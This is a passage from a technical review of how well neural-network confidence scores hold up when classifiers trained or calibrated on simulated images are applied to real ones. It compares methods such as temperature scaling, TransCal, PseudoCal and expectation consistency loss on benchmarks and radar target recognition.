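A simple classifier that used only the average and spread of red, green and blue in each image could separate simulated from real images almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. But this colour difference had little effect on how often the terrain classifier was right at a given confidence.

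On the real patches, temperature scaling did about as well as isotonic regression, which Argüello Ron and colleagues single out, and the uncertainty intervals of all three methods overlap. Unlike temperature scaling, isotonic regression and Platt scaling can change the predicted class, because they fit a separate function for each class. They raised accuracy on the real patches from 58% to 67% and 65%, respectively.

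A low ECE after correction is also possible without distinguishing between patches. If the developer had given every patch a confidence of 0.604, which was the accuracy on simulated patches, the ECE on real patches would have been 0.604 − 0.581 (the accuracy on real patches) = 0.023, lower than with any of the three methods. The published results after correction include accuracy and ECE but not the Brier score, so it is unclear how well the corrected scores separate reliable answers from doubtful ones.

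The change in calibration error also differed by terrain type. Without correction, the error for ground rose from 0.253 on simulated patches to 0.324 on real ones, while the error for wood fell slightly. A robot that walks mostly on bare ground would therefore see a larger change than the average over all classes suggests.

The test also left out mixed and unlabelled patches, which are difficult cases that a robot will meet. With all patches included, about 30% of them without a clear terrain label, accuracy was 43% on simulated images and 42% on real ones, and ECE was 0.56 and 0.57 respectively. Much of the increase in ECE comes from the scoring, because the reference labels have no background class and the classifier could hardly be right on patches without a clear label. Still, these patches pose a problem similar to that of confusers in target recognition.

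### Why the segmenter seemed to improve

The segmenter had an ECE before correction of 0.448 and an accuracy of 54% on simulated images, compared with 0.035 and 98.5% on real ones. These figures cover only pixels that it labelled and whose true class was grass, gravel or wood, so they don't show that it performed better on real images overall. Its emission coverage, the share of all pixels that it labelled, was 6.0% in the simulated test images and 1.0% in the real ones.

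An invented example shows how the two effects combine. A segmenter labels 60 of 1,000 simulated pixels and gets 33 right, then labels 10 of 1,000 real pixels and gets all 10 right. Its accuracy rises from 55% to 100%, but it labels fewer than a third as many pixels correctly. Neither accuracy nor ECE includes the 990 real pixels the segmenter left unlabeled.

The confidence threshold was only 0.001, so a strict threshold did not cause the low coverage. The segmenter assigned hardly any region even a 0.1% chance of belonging to one of its classes. Coverage should not be complete, because some of the scene belongs to none of the nine classes, but about seven in ten patches in both test sets showed mostly a single type of terrain.

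The labels were also concentrated in a few images. Argüello Ron and colleagues show one real photograph in which the segmenter labelled 44% of the pixels. If it is one of the 72 test photographs, it contains more than half of all the labelled pixels in the set. The ECE of 0.035 may therefore reflect a handful of easy photographs.

Temperature scaling fitted on simulated images raised ECE on the real images from 0.035 to 0.642. On the simulated images, the segmenter's confidence scores were widely spread with two peaks, and many of its confident answers were wrong, so the fitted temperature was very high, $T = 18.96$. On the real images, almost all labelled pixels had a confidence near 1 and were correct, but the same temperature lowered their confidence too.

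The size of the effect follows from the softmax formula. Suppose the top class leads each of the other eight by 27 in raw score, which gives a confidence of practically 1. Dividing by 18.96 reduces the lead to 1.42, and the confidence becomes

$$\frac{e^{1.42}}{e^{1.42}+8} = 0.34$$

The average confidence calculated from the reported figures is about the same. If the segmenter is underconfident throughout, its average confidence is its accuracy minus its ECE, or 0.985 − 0.642 = 0.343. Platt scaling and isotonic regression also made the segmenter underconfident on real images, but less so.

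Part of the failure came from the calibration set rather than the change to real photographs. After isotonic regression, ECE on the simulated test images was still 0.301, although these came from the same simulator as the images used for fitting. The fit used 651,621 pixels, but they came from only 104 images. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so counting pixels instead of images can easily overstate how much data there is for recalibration. The two simulated sets also differed in content, as the segmenter labelled 0.23% of the pixels as wood in the validation set and 0.56% in the test set.

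Argüello Ron and colleagues recommend checking any correction on real images before use and reporting emission coverage next to accuracy and calibration. They also built prediction sets from the simulated validation images, and the results depended strongly on the method. The study is limited to one arena, two models and 72 real test images.

### Driving simulators and car detectors

*Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Bhatt, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a calibration based on images from the driving simulator CARLA carried over to real driving images. It attributes this to matching distributions of confidence scores for correct predictions. Such a match does not ensure that calibration carries over, because calibration also depends on the wrong predictions. If 80 correct and 5 wrong predictions have a confidence of 0.90, accuracy at that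 level is 94%, but with 40 wrong predictions it is 67%. In *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, Dolgov (2026) used rendered images to calibrate prediction regions that would contain a spacecraft's true orientation 90% of the time, but they contained it in only 9% to 15% of photographs under harsh light.

Several groups have studied car detectors trained on Sim10k, a set of 10,000 simulated street images. In *Synergizing between Self-Training and Adversarial Learning for Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2021), such a detector was poorly calibrated on Cityscapes, a set of real street photographs, while one trained on Cityscapes was much better calibrated. *Cal-DETR* (2023) added temperature scaling and measured detection ECE, which compares confidence with the share of boxes that have the right class and enough overlap with the true box.

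The table shows detection ECE in percent. BDD100k consists of real driving photographs, and Foggy Cityscapes adds simulated fog to Cityscapes photographs.

| Detector trained on | Temperature fitted on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sim10k | Sim10k | Sim10k | 10.3 | 15.7 |
| Sim10k | Sim10k | BDD100k | 7.3 | 10.5 |
| Cityscapes | BDD100k | Cityscapes | 13.8 | 12.6 |
| Cityscapes | BDD100k | Foggy Cityscapes | 19.5 | 14.6 |
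| Cityscapes | BDD100k | BDD100k | 11.7 | 24.5 |

A temperature fitted on simulated images increased the error on both real photographs and other simulated images. The largest increase came when the calibration and test images were both photographs from BDD100k, so the method failed even without a shift from simulation to reality. One possible reason is that the fit minimised a loss for the class alone, while detection ECE also requires a well-placed box. Another is that the BDD100k test used only daylight photographs, while the calibration images may have been more mixed. Either way, the results for Sim10k are weak evidence about transfer from simulation.

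These results show the coverage problem again, because detection ECE excludes the cars a detector misses. Before correction, the Sim10k detector had a lower detection ECE on real photographs (7.3%) than on simulated images (10.3%), although its average precision fell from 65.9 on simulated images to 23.5 on real ones.

### Images generated to match the expected conditions

In the arena experiment, the simulated validation images copied the scene but not the conditions that made real images easy or hard for the segmenter. In an earlier study, *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) instead generated calibration images for a particular change in conditions. They wanted to correct the confidence of 40 Cityscapes-trained segmenters for fog, rain, snow, night and streets in India.

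They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, and added a network that makes it follow a given layout. The layout came from the hand-drawn labels of Cityscapes photographs, which show where the road, cars and buildings are, and the text prompt named the new condition. Each generated picture therefore came with labels, and they needed no photograph of the new condition. For each segmenter and condition, they fitted temperatures on the generated pictures and then measured ECE on real photographs.

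The table shows the percentage of segmenters whose ECE on the real photographs fell after the correction.

| Generated calibration images | India | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expected condition only | 72.5% | 92.5% | 100% | 95% | 90% |
| A mix of 28 places, seasons and weather types | 78.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The mix contained only 64 pictures per condition. When the team left rain out of the mix, the correction still helped all the segmenters on real rain, so the developer may not need to guess the exact condition. The two rows are only roughly comparable, because 78.6% can't be a share of 40 models, so that run probably used a different number. The percentages also count any improvement, however small.

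Loiseau and colleagues also fitted temperatures on real Cityscapes photographs, which show the conditions the segmenters were trained on. These temperatures worked clearly worse on the new conditions than those fitted on generated pictures, probably because the segmenters make too few errors on familiar photographs, so the fitted temperature is too low for a snowy street. Generated snow doesn't have to look perfect if the segmenters fail on it about as often as they do on real snow.

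Real photographs of the new conditions gave the best corrections overall. The main experiment fitted one temperature per class on the generated pictures but a single temperature per model on the real ones, so an even comparison might have shown a larger or smaller lead. In a separate test on generated pictures, per-class temperatures helped the stronger segmenters and hurt the weaker ones. The comparison with familiar Cityscapes photographs does not have this problem because it used a single temperature on both sides.

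These results are from 2023, and image generators have improved since. With the larger generator SDXL, the team could already predict more accurately which segmenters would do well in real fog and in India, but it did not repeat the calibration experiment with SDXL. Moving from streets to military targets is a bigger obstacle, because Stable Diffusion was trained on huge numbers of photographs, including snow and night scenes, and the layouts came from real streets. A developer who has no measured radar image of a foreign tank has no comparable generator and would have to simulate harder conditions, such as rougher ground or more noise.

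Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *AUGCAL*, give a theoretical argument for making simulated images more like real ones before calibration. Under covariate shift, with $\ell$ now a calibration loss and $w$ the importance weight introduced earlier, they derive

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{meas}}[\ell] \;\le\; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{sim}}\bigl[w^2\bigr] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{sim}}\bigl[\ell^2\bigr]$$

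The first term on the right grows with the distance between the simulated and measured image distributions, and the second is small if the network is well calibrated on simulated images. The inequality is a reason to reduce both, but the bound is loose. The weights average 1 over the simulated images, so their mean square is at least 1 and the right side is at least 0.5. A loss like ECE can't exceed 1, so the bound allows very poor calibration even when the two distributions are identical.

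### Radar data from two measured scenes

A change from one real dataset to another can do more harm than the change from simulation to reality did in the arena. For *Investigation of Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra*, Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2021) mounted a radar on the front bumper of a car and drove past seven kinds of object, including cars, bicycles, pedestrians and stop signs. They recorded two scenes, which differed in layout, driving patterns and, for some classes, the objects themselves, such as the models of car.

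They trained ten small networks on 192,186 samples from the first scene and fitted the corrections on 2,446 samples from a separate drive through it. They tested on another drive through the first scene and on the second scene. Besides temperature scaling, they tried I-Max, which sorts scores into bins chosen to keep as much information about the class as possible, and a Gaussian process, which fits a flexible curve to the scores.

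| Correction | ECE, first scene | ECE, second scene | Average confidence of wrong answers, second scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.117 | 0.307 | 0.85 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.064 | 0.224 | 0.74 |
| I-Max | 0.011 | 0.155 | 0.66 |
| Gaussian process | 0.019 | 0.134 | 0.62 |

All three corrections helped in the second scene, but the networks remained overconfident. I-Max and the Gaussian process nearly removed the calibration error in the first scene but left 0.13 to 0.16 in the second. Temperature scaling did worse in both, which suggests that its single parameter was too simple to correct these scores. With more than 2,000 calibration samples, the more flexible methods could be fitted with little risk of overfitting.

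Accuracy fell from 82% in the first scene to 59% in the second, but the uncorrected networks' average confidence fell only from about 0.93 to 0.90. These confidence values are again estimated from accuracy and ECE, which is possible because the uncorrected networks were overconfident throughout. In the rescue arena, the terrain classifier's accuracy dropped by only two points, so much less correction was needed. The size of the accuracy drop explains the two outcomes better than whether the calibration data were simulated or measured.

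Patel and colleagues also damaged the radar signals artificially at three levels of severity. Average accuracy fell to 76%, 51% and 37%, while confidence stayed high. Confidence was also very high when the networks were tested on five kinds of object absent from their training data, including sandbags and concrete blocks. The corrections reduced this confidence, but they can't enable a network to identify an object as unknown.

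*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) gives another example in which both datasets are real. It fitted temperatures on chest X-rays from CheXpert and applied them unchanged to chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. The effect on ECE was mixed, but confidence in wrong predictions rose consistently. The fitted temperatures were below 1, so the limit of $T \ge 1$ described earlier would have prevented the rise.

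### No direct test on military targets

No published study appears to have fitted a calibration correction on SAMPLE's simulated images and scored it on the measured ones, or to have done the same for a target recogniser in service. The closest work is *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025). It compares temperature scaling, isotonic regression and other corrections on MSTAR, using 10% to 100% of the training data, but all 3,671 images are measured. Kim and colleagues and Camus and colleagues ran simulated-to-measured experiments but reported accuracy, not calibration.

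The accuracy results suggest what a test might find. The latest classifiers trained on Salsa images were nearly seven points less accurate on measured test images than on simulated ones, compared with a drop of two points for the terrain classifier and 22 for the car radar. On the harder version of SAMPLE, Camus and colleagues reached at most 66% accuracy, even after adding random shifts to the training images. If such a classifier is right on nearly all simulated images, a temperature fitted on them would probably leave it badly overconfident on measured ones.

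The test would need no new measurements. A developer could hold back some of SAMPLE's simulated images, fit the correction on them, and compare confidence with accuracy on the 539 measured images. If those 539 images were independent, an accuracy of 90% would have a standard error of 1.3 points. They provide less evidence than that because they all show the same ten vehicles that the simulated images copy. A good result would apply to those vehicles, and testing whether it holds for another T-72 would require measured images of that tank.

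## Large image benchmarks: correcting confidence without measured labels

Fitting a correction on measured images requires someone to label the vehicle in each one. A developer may have only unlabelled measured images, or no measured images at all. Most research on these two situations uses large public collections of ordinary pictures. The collection closest to simulated target images is VisDA, which has about 152,000 simulated images and 55,000 photographs of objects from the same 12 classes.

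Afrin and Shihab prove that, without measured labels, no method works for every kind of change. Each method therefore needs an assumption about how the simulated and measured images are related, usually covariate shift.

### Adaptation and confident mistakes

Developers use unlabelled measured images more often to raise accuracy than to correct confidence. In domain adaptation, they train the network on both labelled simulated images and unlabelled measured ones. Entropy minimisation, one form of this, trains the network to give most of the probability to a single class on each measured image. Self-training, another form, uses the network's own predictions on those images as labels. Both methods raise confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones.

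Wang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, compared adaptation methods on Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects in four styles. The methods with higher accuracy also had a higher ECE.

In 2023, Chattopadhyay and colleagues described a related problem in street scenes. They adapted segmenters by training them on about 25,000 labelled frames from the video game GTA V and on unlabelled Cityscapes photographs. The standard score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class, averaged over classes. A segmenter trained only on game frames scored 53%, an adapted one 76%, and one trained on real photographs about 81%.

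Better adaptation also made the errors more confident. With an older segmenter, self-training gave an overlap of 64%, compared with 48% for entropy minimisation, but the average confidence of its wrong predictions was 86% instead of 76%. An analyst who looked only at ECE would have missed this increase, since ECE fell from 4.9% to 3.5%, probably because the segmenter made fewer errors.

Their method, AUGCAL, makes two changes to the training. The first replaces the simulated images with randomly altered versions. One way to alter them is to split each image into coarse and fine patterns with a Fourier transform, randomly change the strength of these patterns, most of all the fine ones, and put the image back together. On VisDA, this reduced a measure of the distance between simulated and real images by 13%. The second change adds a calibration loss, calculated on each batch of altered simulated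 images:

$$L_{\mathrm{cal}} = |\mathrm{acc} - \mathrm{conf}|$$

This is the lower bound on ECE from the theory section, so it can be zero when ECE is not. It also uses only simulated labels. If the network classifies nearly all the simulated training images correctly, the loss pushes average confidence toward 1, unless the alterations make the images hard enough to cause errors.

The table shows results on photographs before and after AUGCAL, in percent. The score is overlap for street scenes and accuracy for VisDA.

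| Task and network | Score | ECE | Average confidence of wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streets, entropy minimisation | 47.8 → 50.0 | 4.9 → 3.2 | 75.8 → 74.3 |
| Streets, self-training | 64.1 → 64.0 | 3.5 → 2.6 | 86.5 → 84.1 |
| VisDA, ResNet-101 | 81.0 → 84.3 | 14.3 → 11.9 | 82.8 → 81.1 |
| VisDA, vision transformer | 92.5 → 92.9 | 7.7 → 6.8 | 89.1 → 85.7 |

AUGCAL lowered ECE in every row with almost no loss of accuracy, but wrong predictions still had an average confidence of 74% to 86%. For ResNet-101 on VisDA, both ECE values have standard errors of more than one point, so that improvement may be due to chance.

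Chattopadhyay and colleagues also held back a fifth of VisDA's simulated images and fitted a temperature on them. This temperature raised the AUGCAL-trained transformer's ECE on photographs from 7.2% to 8.0% and the average confidence of its wrong predictions from 88% to 93%. The result was almost the same when they altered the held-back images before fitting the temperature. This agrees with the theory that a temperature raises confidence when it is fitted on simulated images that are too easy.

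### TransCal: weighted simulated images

Wang and colleagues proposed TransCal to correct an adapted network after training. It builds on the importance weights from the theory section and works as follows:

1. The developer trains the adapted network and keeps some labelled simulated images out of the training set.
2. The network computes features for the simulated training images and the unlabelled measured images. A simple second classifier (logistic regression) learns to tell the two kinds apart from these features.
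3. The second classifier's output gives a weight for every held-out simulated image, and TransCal raises each weight to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.
4. The weighted images give an estimate of ECE on measured images, which TransCal adjusts to make it less dependent on chance.
5. A search finds the temperature and the $\lambda$ for which this estimate is lowest.

Raising the weights to the power $\lambda$ makes them less extreme. In the earlier example, ten of 10,000 simulated images had a weight of 990 and the rest had 0.01, so the effective sample size was about 10. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the weights become 31.5 and 0.1, and the effective sample size rises to about 173. But the ten images that resemble measured ones now have 24% of the total weight instead of 99%, so the estimate again depends mostly on images that look simulated. The search also picks the $\lambda$ that makes the estimated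 error small, but a small estimated error doesn't show that the estimate is right.

The adjustment in step 4, called a control variate, uses the fact that correct importance weights average 1. If $\hat E$ is the estimated error, $\ell$ the contribution of one image before weighting and $\bar w$ the average weight in the held-out set, the adjusted estimate is

$$\hat E^{*} = \hat E - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w\ell,\, w)}{\mathrm{Var}(w)}\,(\bar w - 1)$$

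Suppose the weights in one held-out set average 1.2, the estimated error is 0.30 and the fraction is 0.25. The set contains too many heavily weighted images, so the estimate is probably too high, and the formula lowers it to 0.25. A second adjustment corrects the estimate in the same way, using the share of correct predictions on simulated images.

Wang and colleagues tested TransCal on VisDA with two adaptation methods, MDD and MCD. The oracle in the table is a temperature fitted with the photographs' labels, which the other methods don't use. All figures are ECE on photographs, in percent.

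| Correction | MDD | MCD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | 25.7 |
| Temperature fitted on simulated images | 29.1 | 23.2 |
| Earlier weighting method (CPCS) | 30.4 | 22.9 |
| TransCal | 16.1 | 7.8 |
| Oracle | 7.4 | 1.8 |

TransCal achieved 62% of the oracle's improvement for MDD and 75% for MCD. The earlier weighting method achieved almost none for MDD, so weights alone weren't enough. In a separate test on Office-Home, most of TransCal's gain came from stabilising the estimate. Its average ECE was 13.5%. Removing the power $\lambda$ raised this to 14.5%, and removing the control variates raised it to 18.6%, worse than the 16.8% from ordinary temperature scaling.

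### PseudoCal: labels from mixed images

*PseudoCal* (2023) calibrates the classifier on a labelled set built from the unlabelled measured images alone. The aim is for confidence and accuracy to be related in this set as they are in the real measured images.

The network first predicts a class for every measured image. The developer then blends pairs of images with different predicted classes, for example 65% of an image classified as a tank and 35% of one classified as a truck. Each blend is labelled with the predicted class of the image that has the larger share, here "tank". The network's prediction for the blend counts as correct if it matches this label and as wrong otherwise. The developer fits a temperature on the blends as if they were ordinary labelled images.

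This assumes that images near the boundary between two classes are often misclassified, and that blending in a little of another image often changes their predicted class. Both are less likely for images far from any boundary. The blends can therefore contain about the right share of errors at each confidence level, even though some of the predicted labels are wrong.

The assumption fails when the network's errors are confident and consistent. For example, a simulator might give the T-72 an echo that belongs to the T-62, causing the network to confidently classify measured T-72s as "T-62". A blend that is mostly T-72 would then get the label "T-62", the network would again predict "T-62", and the method would count the error as a correct answer. Blending may also suit photographs better than radar images, where it would place the bright points of two vehicles on top of each other.

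### Expectation consistency loss

Dong and colleagues change the network's training instead of correcting its scores afterwards. Their condition from the theory section requires images with the same confidence to have the same expected accuracy in both domains. Their expectation consistency loss (ECL) measures how far the network is from meeting this condition.

A second output layer on the same network estimates the probability of each class from the image. It learns from labelled simulated images, and the shared layers stay fixed while it does so. The training program then sorts the simulated and measured images into bins by the main classifier's confidence. For each bin $m$, it averages the second layer's estimate of how likely the main classifier is to be right, once over simulated images ($\bar a_m^{\,\mathrm{sim}}$) and once over measured ones ($\bar a_m^{\,\mathrm{meas}}$). The loss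 is

$$L_{\mathrm{ECL}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m^{\mathrm{meas}}|}{n_{\mathrm{meas}}}\,\bigl|\bar a_m^{\,\mathrm{sim}} - \bar a_m^{\,\mathrm{meas}}\bigr|$$

where $n_{\mathrm{meas}}$ is the number of measured images and $|B_m^{\mathrm{meas}}|$ the number of them in the bin.

In the earlier example of vehicles hidden by trees, all images had a confidence of 0.90, and expected accuracy was 0.90 on simulated images and 0.70 on measured ones, so the loss would be 0.20. Training can lower it by giving hidden vehicles a lower confidence than vehicles in the open. Each bin then contains images that are about equally difficult, and the share of hidden vehicles no longer matters.

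Sorting images into bins gives no useful gradient, so the program assigns each image partly to several nearby bins. A training batch also has too few images for a reliable average in every bin, so the program maintains a running average for each bin over many batches. The trained network needs no correction step in use, but the developer has to retrain it for every new set of measured images.

Dong and colleagues compared ECL with the two other methods on three sets of digits: MNIST (handwritten), USPS (from envelopes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They trained on two sets and tested on the third. The table gives ECE in percent for LeNet-5, a small early network, averaged over ten runs. The oracle here is a network trained with a calibration loss on labelled images from the test domain.

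| Correction | MNIST | USPS | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 22.9 | 61.9 |
| Temperature scaling | 27.7 | 22.7 | 61.3 |
| TransCal | 26.9 | 21.8 | 63.7 |
| PseudoCal | 9.1 | 8.9 | 52.4 |
| ECL | 8.5 | 8.1 | 21.5 |
| Oracle | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

On MNIST and USPS, PseudoCal and ECL each reduced ECE by about two thirds, with ECL ahead by less than one percentage point. SVHN is harder. An ECE of 62% means that an overconfident network is right on at most 38% of the images, so most of PseudoCal's labels are wrong, which probably explains why it helped so little. ECL reduced ECE to 21.5%, compared with 23.7% for a method based on worst-case training and 1% for the oracle.

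These digits are all handwritten, printed or photographed, and Dong and colleagues' other image tests used photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. ECL's advantage over TransCal may therefore not hold for simulated images. TransCal worked well on VisDA but hardly helped LeNet-5 on any of the digit sets. A developer without measured labels would have had no way to tell whether TransCal had helped.

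### Without any measured images

A developer cannot use any of the three methods for a foreign tank that no available radar has imaged, but can still choose how to train the network and what to add to the calibration set. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, compared such choices by training 420 models on eight classification tasks. Four tasks used medical images, such as mammograms from different scanners and tissue samples with different stains. The other four used photographs, such as wildlife pictures from new locations, though the test images in one of them, DomainNet, were in other styles. None of the tasks involved training on simulated images and testing on real ones.

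They compared five training losses: ordinary cross-entropy, label smoothing, focal loss (which gives less weight to easy images), entropy regularisation (which rewards spread-out probabilities), and entropy regularisation with label smoothing. Without recalibration, entropy regularisation with label smoothing had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks for networks trained from scratch. On two photograph tasks, its ECE was half that of cross-entropy. After recalibration, no loss was consistently better than cross-entropy, so a developer who plans to recalibrate can keep using cross-entropy.

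The most effective recalibration for a single network added unrelated images to the calibration set. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures, about one for every ten ordinary calibration images. With these photographs, temperature scaling did at least as well under shift as a more complicated method designed for shift. The textures helped even when the task was reading mammograms, but on several tasks they increased ECE on images like those in the training set.

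The two-class model from the theory section shows how this can work. It gave every image a confidence of 0.88, and fitting the temperature on simulated images, 99% of which it classified correctly, raised that to 0.99. Suppose the developer adds ten unrelated images to every 100 simulated ones, with a target probability of one half for each class, and the model also gives them a confidence of 0.88. The fitted confidence is then 104/110, or 0.95, and the temperature is 0.70 instead of 0.44. The unrelated images also keep the temperature above zero if the model classifies every simulated image correctly. But the model's accuracy on measured images is 62%, so a confidence of 0.95 is still further from the accuracy than the original 0.88.

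Starting from a large pretrained model helped more consistently. Roschewitz and colleagues found that networks fine-tuned from models such as CLIP and DINOv2 were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, regardless of the recalibration method. After a further test, they attributed the gain to the pretraining rather than to the models' larger size.

Ensembles of three networks also improved calibration. On unfamiliar images, fitting a temperature for each network before averaging the probabilities worked better than fitting one temperature afterwards. This is probably because averaging lowers confidence, which helps on unfamiliar images, and a later fit on familiar images raises it again to correct underconfidence there. On familiar images, fitting one temperature after averaging worked better on several tasks. Adding texture photographs often made ensembles worse,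 perhaps because it lowered their confidence too far.

They therefore recommend starting from a pretrained model and, if there is enough computing power, training several networks, calibrating each one and averaging their predictions. This ensemble procedure gave the best results overall. With a single network, they recommend adding unrelated images to the calibration set.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, start from the idea that networks become overconfident because they rely on fine detail that changes between domains. Late in training, they remove fine detail from some of the training images with the method that JPEG uses for compression. This can make the network underconfident on familiar images, so they also compute the gradient of a calibration loss, $g_{\mathrm{cal}}$, on unfiltered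 training images. If a training step with gradient $g$ would increase that loss, they remove the part responsible:

$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot g_{\mathrm{cal}}}{\lVert g_{\mathrm{cal}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\mathrm{cal}}$$

On tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital, the method reduced ECE from 12.2% to 2.4%, but ordinary mixup training already reached 2.6%. On Office-Home styles unseen in training, the method reduced ECE from 36.5% to 20.4%. Temperature scaling alone lowered the ordinary network's ECE to 15.1%, and combining it with the method lowered ECE only slightly further, to 13.9%.

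In radar images, removing fine detail would suppress speckle, which simulators reproduce poorly, but it would also blur the small bright points that a network uses to recognise a vehicle.

### Relevance to radar and infrared

VisDA has about 12,700 simulated images and 4,600 photographs per class, while researchers usually train on about 80 simulated images per class from SAMPLE. This difference in size matters most for TransCal, whose second classifier estimates weights from network features. ResNet-50, a common network, produces 2,048 features per image, but SAMPLE's usual training and test sets have only 1,345 images together. With more features than images, logistic regression can nearly always separate two groups perfectly, even if they differ only by chance. The resulting weights would be close to meaningless unless the developer first reduced the number of features. Newer simulators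 can produce far more simulated images, but not more measured ones.

PseudoCal needs fewer images because it fits a single temperature on blended pairs of measured images, and even a few hundred images give many pairs. However, it depends on the classifier being accurate. The best single networks in the SAMPLE experiments were probably accurate enough, but most of those in the first tests with ready-made CAD models were not. The SVHN result suggests that PseudoCal would leave most of the calibration error in these less accurate networks.

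Unlabelled field images also differ from benchmark images. VisDA's photographs show only the 12 classes in the simulated set, but a radar flight over a real area records trucks, farm machinery and other confusers. PseudoCal would label each confuser as a known target, and TransCal would give more weight to simulated images that resemble the confusers.

A radar developer should expect worse results than these benchmarks show, because the benchmark networks were pretrained on real images. The VisDA and street-scene networks in the AUGCAL experiments all began with weights learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, before they were trained on simulated images. A radar network trained only on simulated images lacks this advantage. The measured radar images of civilian vehicles in ATRNet-STAR could provide a similar start, and some of them could also serve as the unrelated images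 in a calibration set, but neither use has been shown to improve calibration on military targets.

The case for infrared is somewhat stronger because infrared images show outlines and shapes much as photographs do. The drone detectors that Liiv and colleagues trained on simulated thermal images also started from photograph-trained weights. Pretrained models improved calibration under shift on medical images too, although one of the models tested had been trained on medical pictures. But pretraining on photographs does not teach a model how a tank's engine deck warms up, so its confidence could still be wrong when the simulated heat pattern is wrong.

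## Adding measured images to training and to calibration

A developer who has a few labelled measured images of the targets can add them to the simulated training set, use them to fine-tune a network already trained on simulated images, or use them as the calibration set. Training and fine-tuning change what the network recognises, while calibration by temperature scaling changes only its confidence.

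Images used for training are unsuitable for calibration, because a network usually classifies them better than new ones. Suppose the two-class model from the theory section trains on 50 measured images until it gets all 50 right, and its accuracy on new measured images is 86%. If the developer fits the temperature on the same 50 images, the lack of errors drives the temperature towards zero and confidence rises to almost 1. If the developer fits it on 50 other measured images, the model would make about seven errors, and the fitted confidence would be close to 0.86.

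*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) notes that the usual solution, splitting the data into separate sets for training, recalibration and testing, is wasteful when data are scarce. It also proves a limit on the bias from reusing the training data for recalibration. The bias is small if the network's outputs reveal little about which examples it learned from. A network that has fitted a few dozen measured images perfectly is unlikely to meet that condition. Platt reused the training data when he introduced his scaling method, but he softened the labels to compensate, as Mattei and Loureiro explain.

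### Measured images in the training mix

Early experiments on SAMPLE varied K, the fraction of training images that were measured, and tested the networks on measured images. Accuracy was about 50% at K = 0, 85% at K = 0.05 and above 90% from K = 0.1. In a training set of 806 images, K = 0.05 is about 40 measured images, or four of each vehicle.

These accuracies limit how overconfident the networks could have been. Average confidence can't exceed 1, so it could be higher than accuracy by at most 50 points at K = 0, 15 points at K = 0.05 and 10 points at K = 0.1 and above. But they don't show that the measured images restored calibration. A network with 85% accuracy and an average confidence of 0.99 makes fewer errors than one with 50% accuracy, but an analyst could hardly tell from its confidence that 15% of its classifications are wrong.

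*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a study of text classifiers, suggests that calibration may not improve steadily as training data are added. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.8 points with 5% of the labelled dataset and by 6.6 points with all of it. ECE was highest with 10% of the data, at 9.6%, and lowest with 20%, at 4.1%. Repeated runs differed by about as much, so the exact order of these results means little. The training program also refitted its temperatures each time on a held-back part of the data, which was only 14 examples at the smallest size. The study recommends checking calibration on separate data drawn from the conditions of use, and this also applies to a radar developer who increases K.

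### Fine-tuning after simulated training

When measured images make up 5% of a training set, the simulated images still account for most of the training loss. Fine-tuning avoids this by using only measured images in the last stage of training. Raeker, Hill and colleagues at the US company KBR tested it on radar images in *Improving SAR ATR using synthetic data via transfer learning* (2023). They simulated the ten MSTAR vehicles at every compass degree in four polarisations, producing 1,440 images per vehicle. They trained a network on these for 100 epochs (passes through the training set), fine-tuned it on a random selection of the measured MSTAR images taken at 17°, and tested it on those taken at 15°.

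Training on simulated images and then fine-tuning on 10% of the measured images gave about the same accuracy as training on 20% of the measured images alone, so the simulated images halved the number of measured images needed. With ordinary pictures, *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025) found a smaller reduction of 13% to 40%.

In another experiment, Raeker and colleagues used SAMPLE's simulated images and tested only the vehicles that SAMPLE and MSTAR share. Accuracy was 64.4% after training on simulated images alone, 77.2% after training on about 45 measured images alone, and 90.6% after training on simulated images and then fine-tuning on the measured ones. Training on simulated images first helped much less when they showed different vehicle types from the measured images. Most of the benefit therefore came from what the network had learned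 about each vehicle rather than about radar images in general.

They also tried freezing some layers, so that fine-tuning could not change them. Freezing the early layers helped slightly when they used 5% to 10% of the measured images. With more measured images, fine-tuning every layer worked better.

The conditions were favourable because the measured images for fine-tuning and testing came from the same flights and showed the same physical vehicles, and the simulated images had the same 15° viewing angle as the test images. However, the team kept only the 500 brightest pixels of each image, which removed most of the background, so the network had less chance to recognise a vehicle by the ground around it.

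Raeker and colleagues did not measure calibration, and their way of fine-tuning could easily produce overconfidence. They trained for more than 200 epochs on the measured images to make sure the network had learned them completely. Guo and colleagues explained that once a network classifies its training images correctly, further training mainly raises its confidence. If the network with 90.6% accuracy had an average confidence of 0.99, its ECE would be at least 8%.

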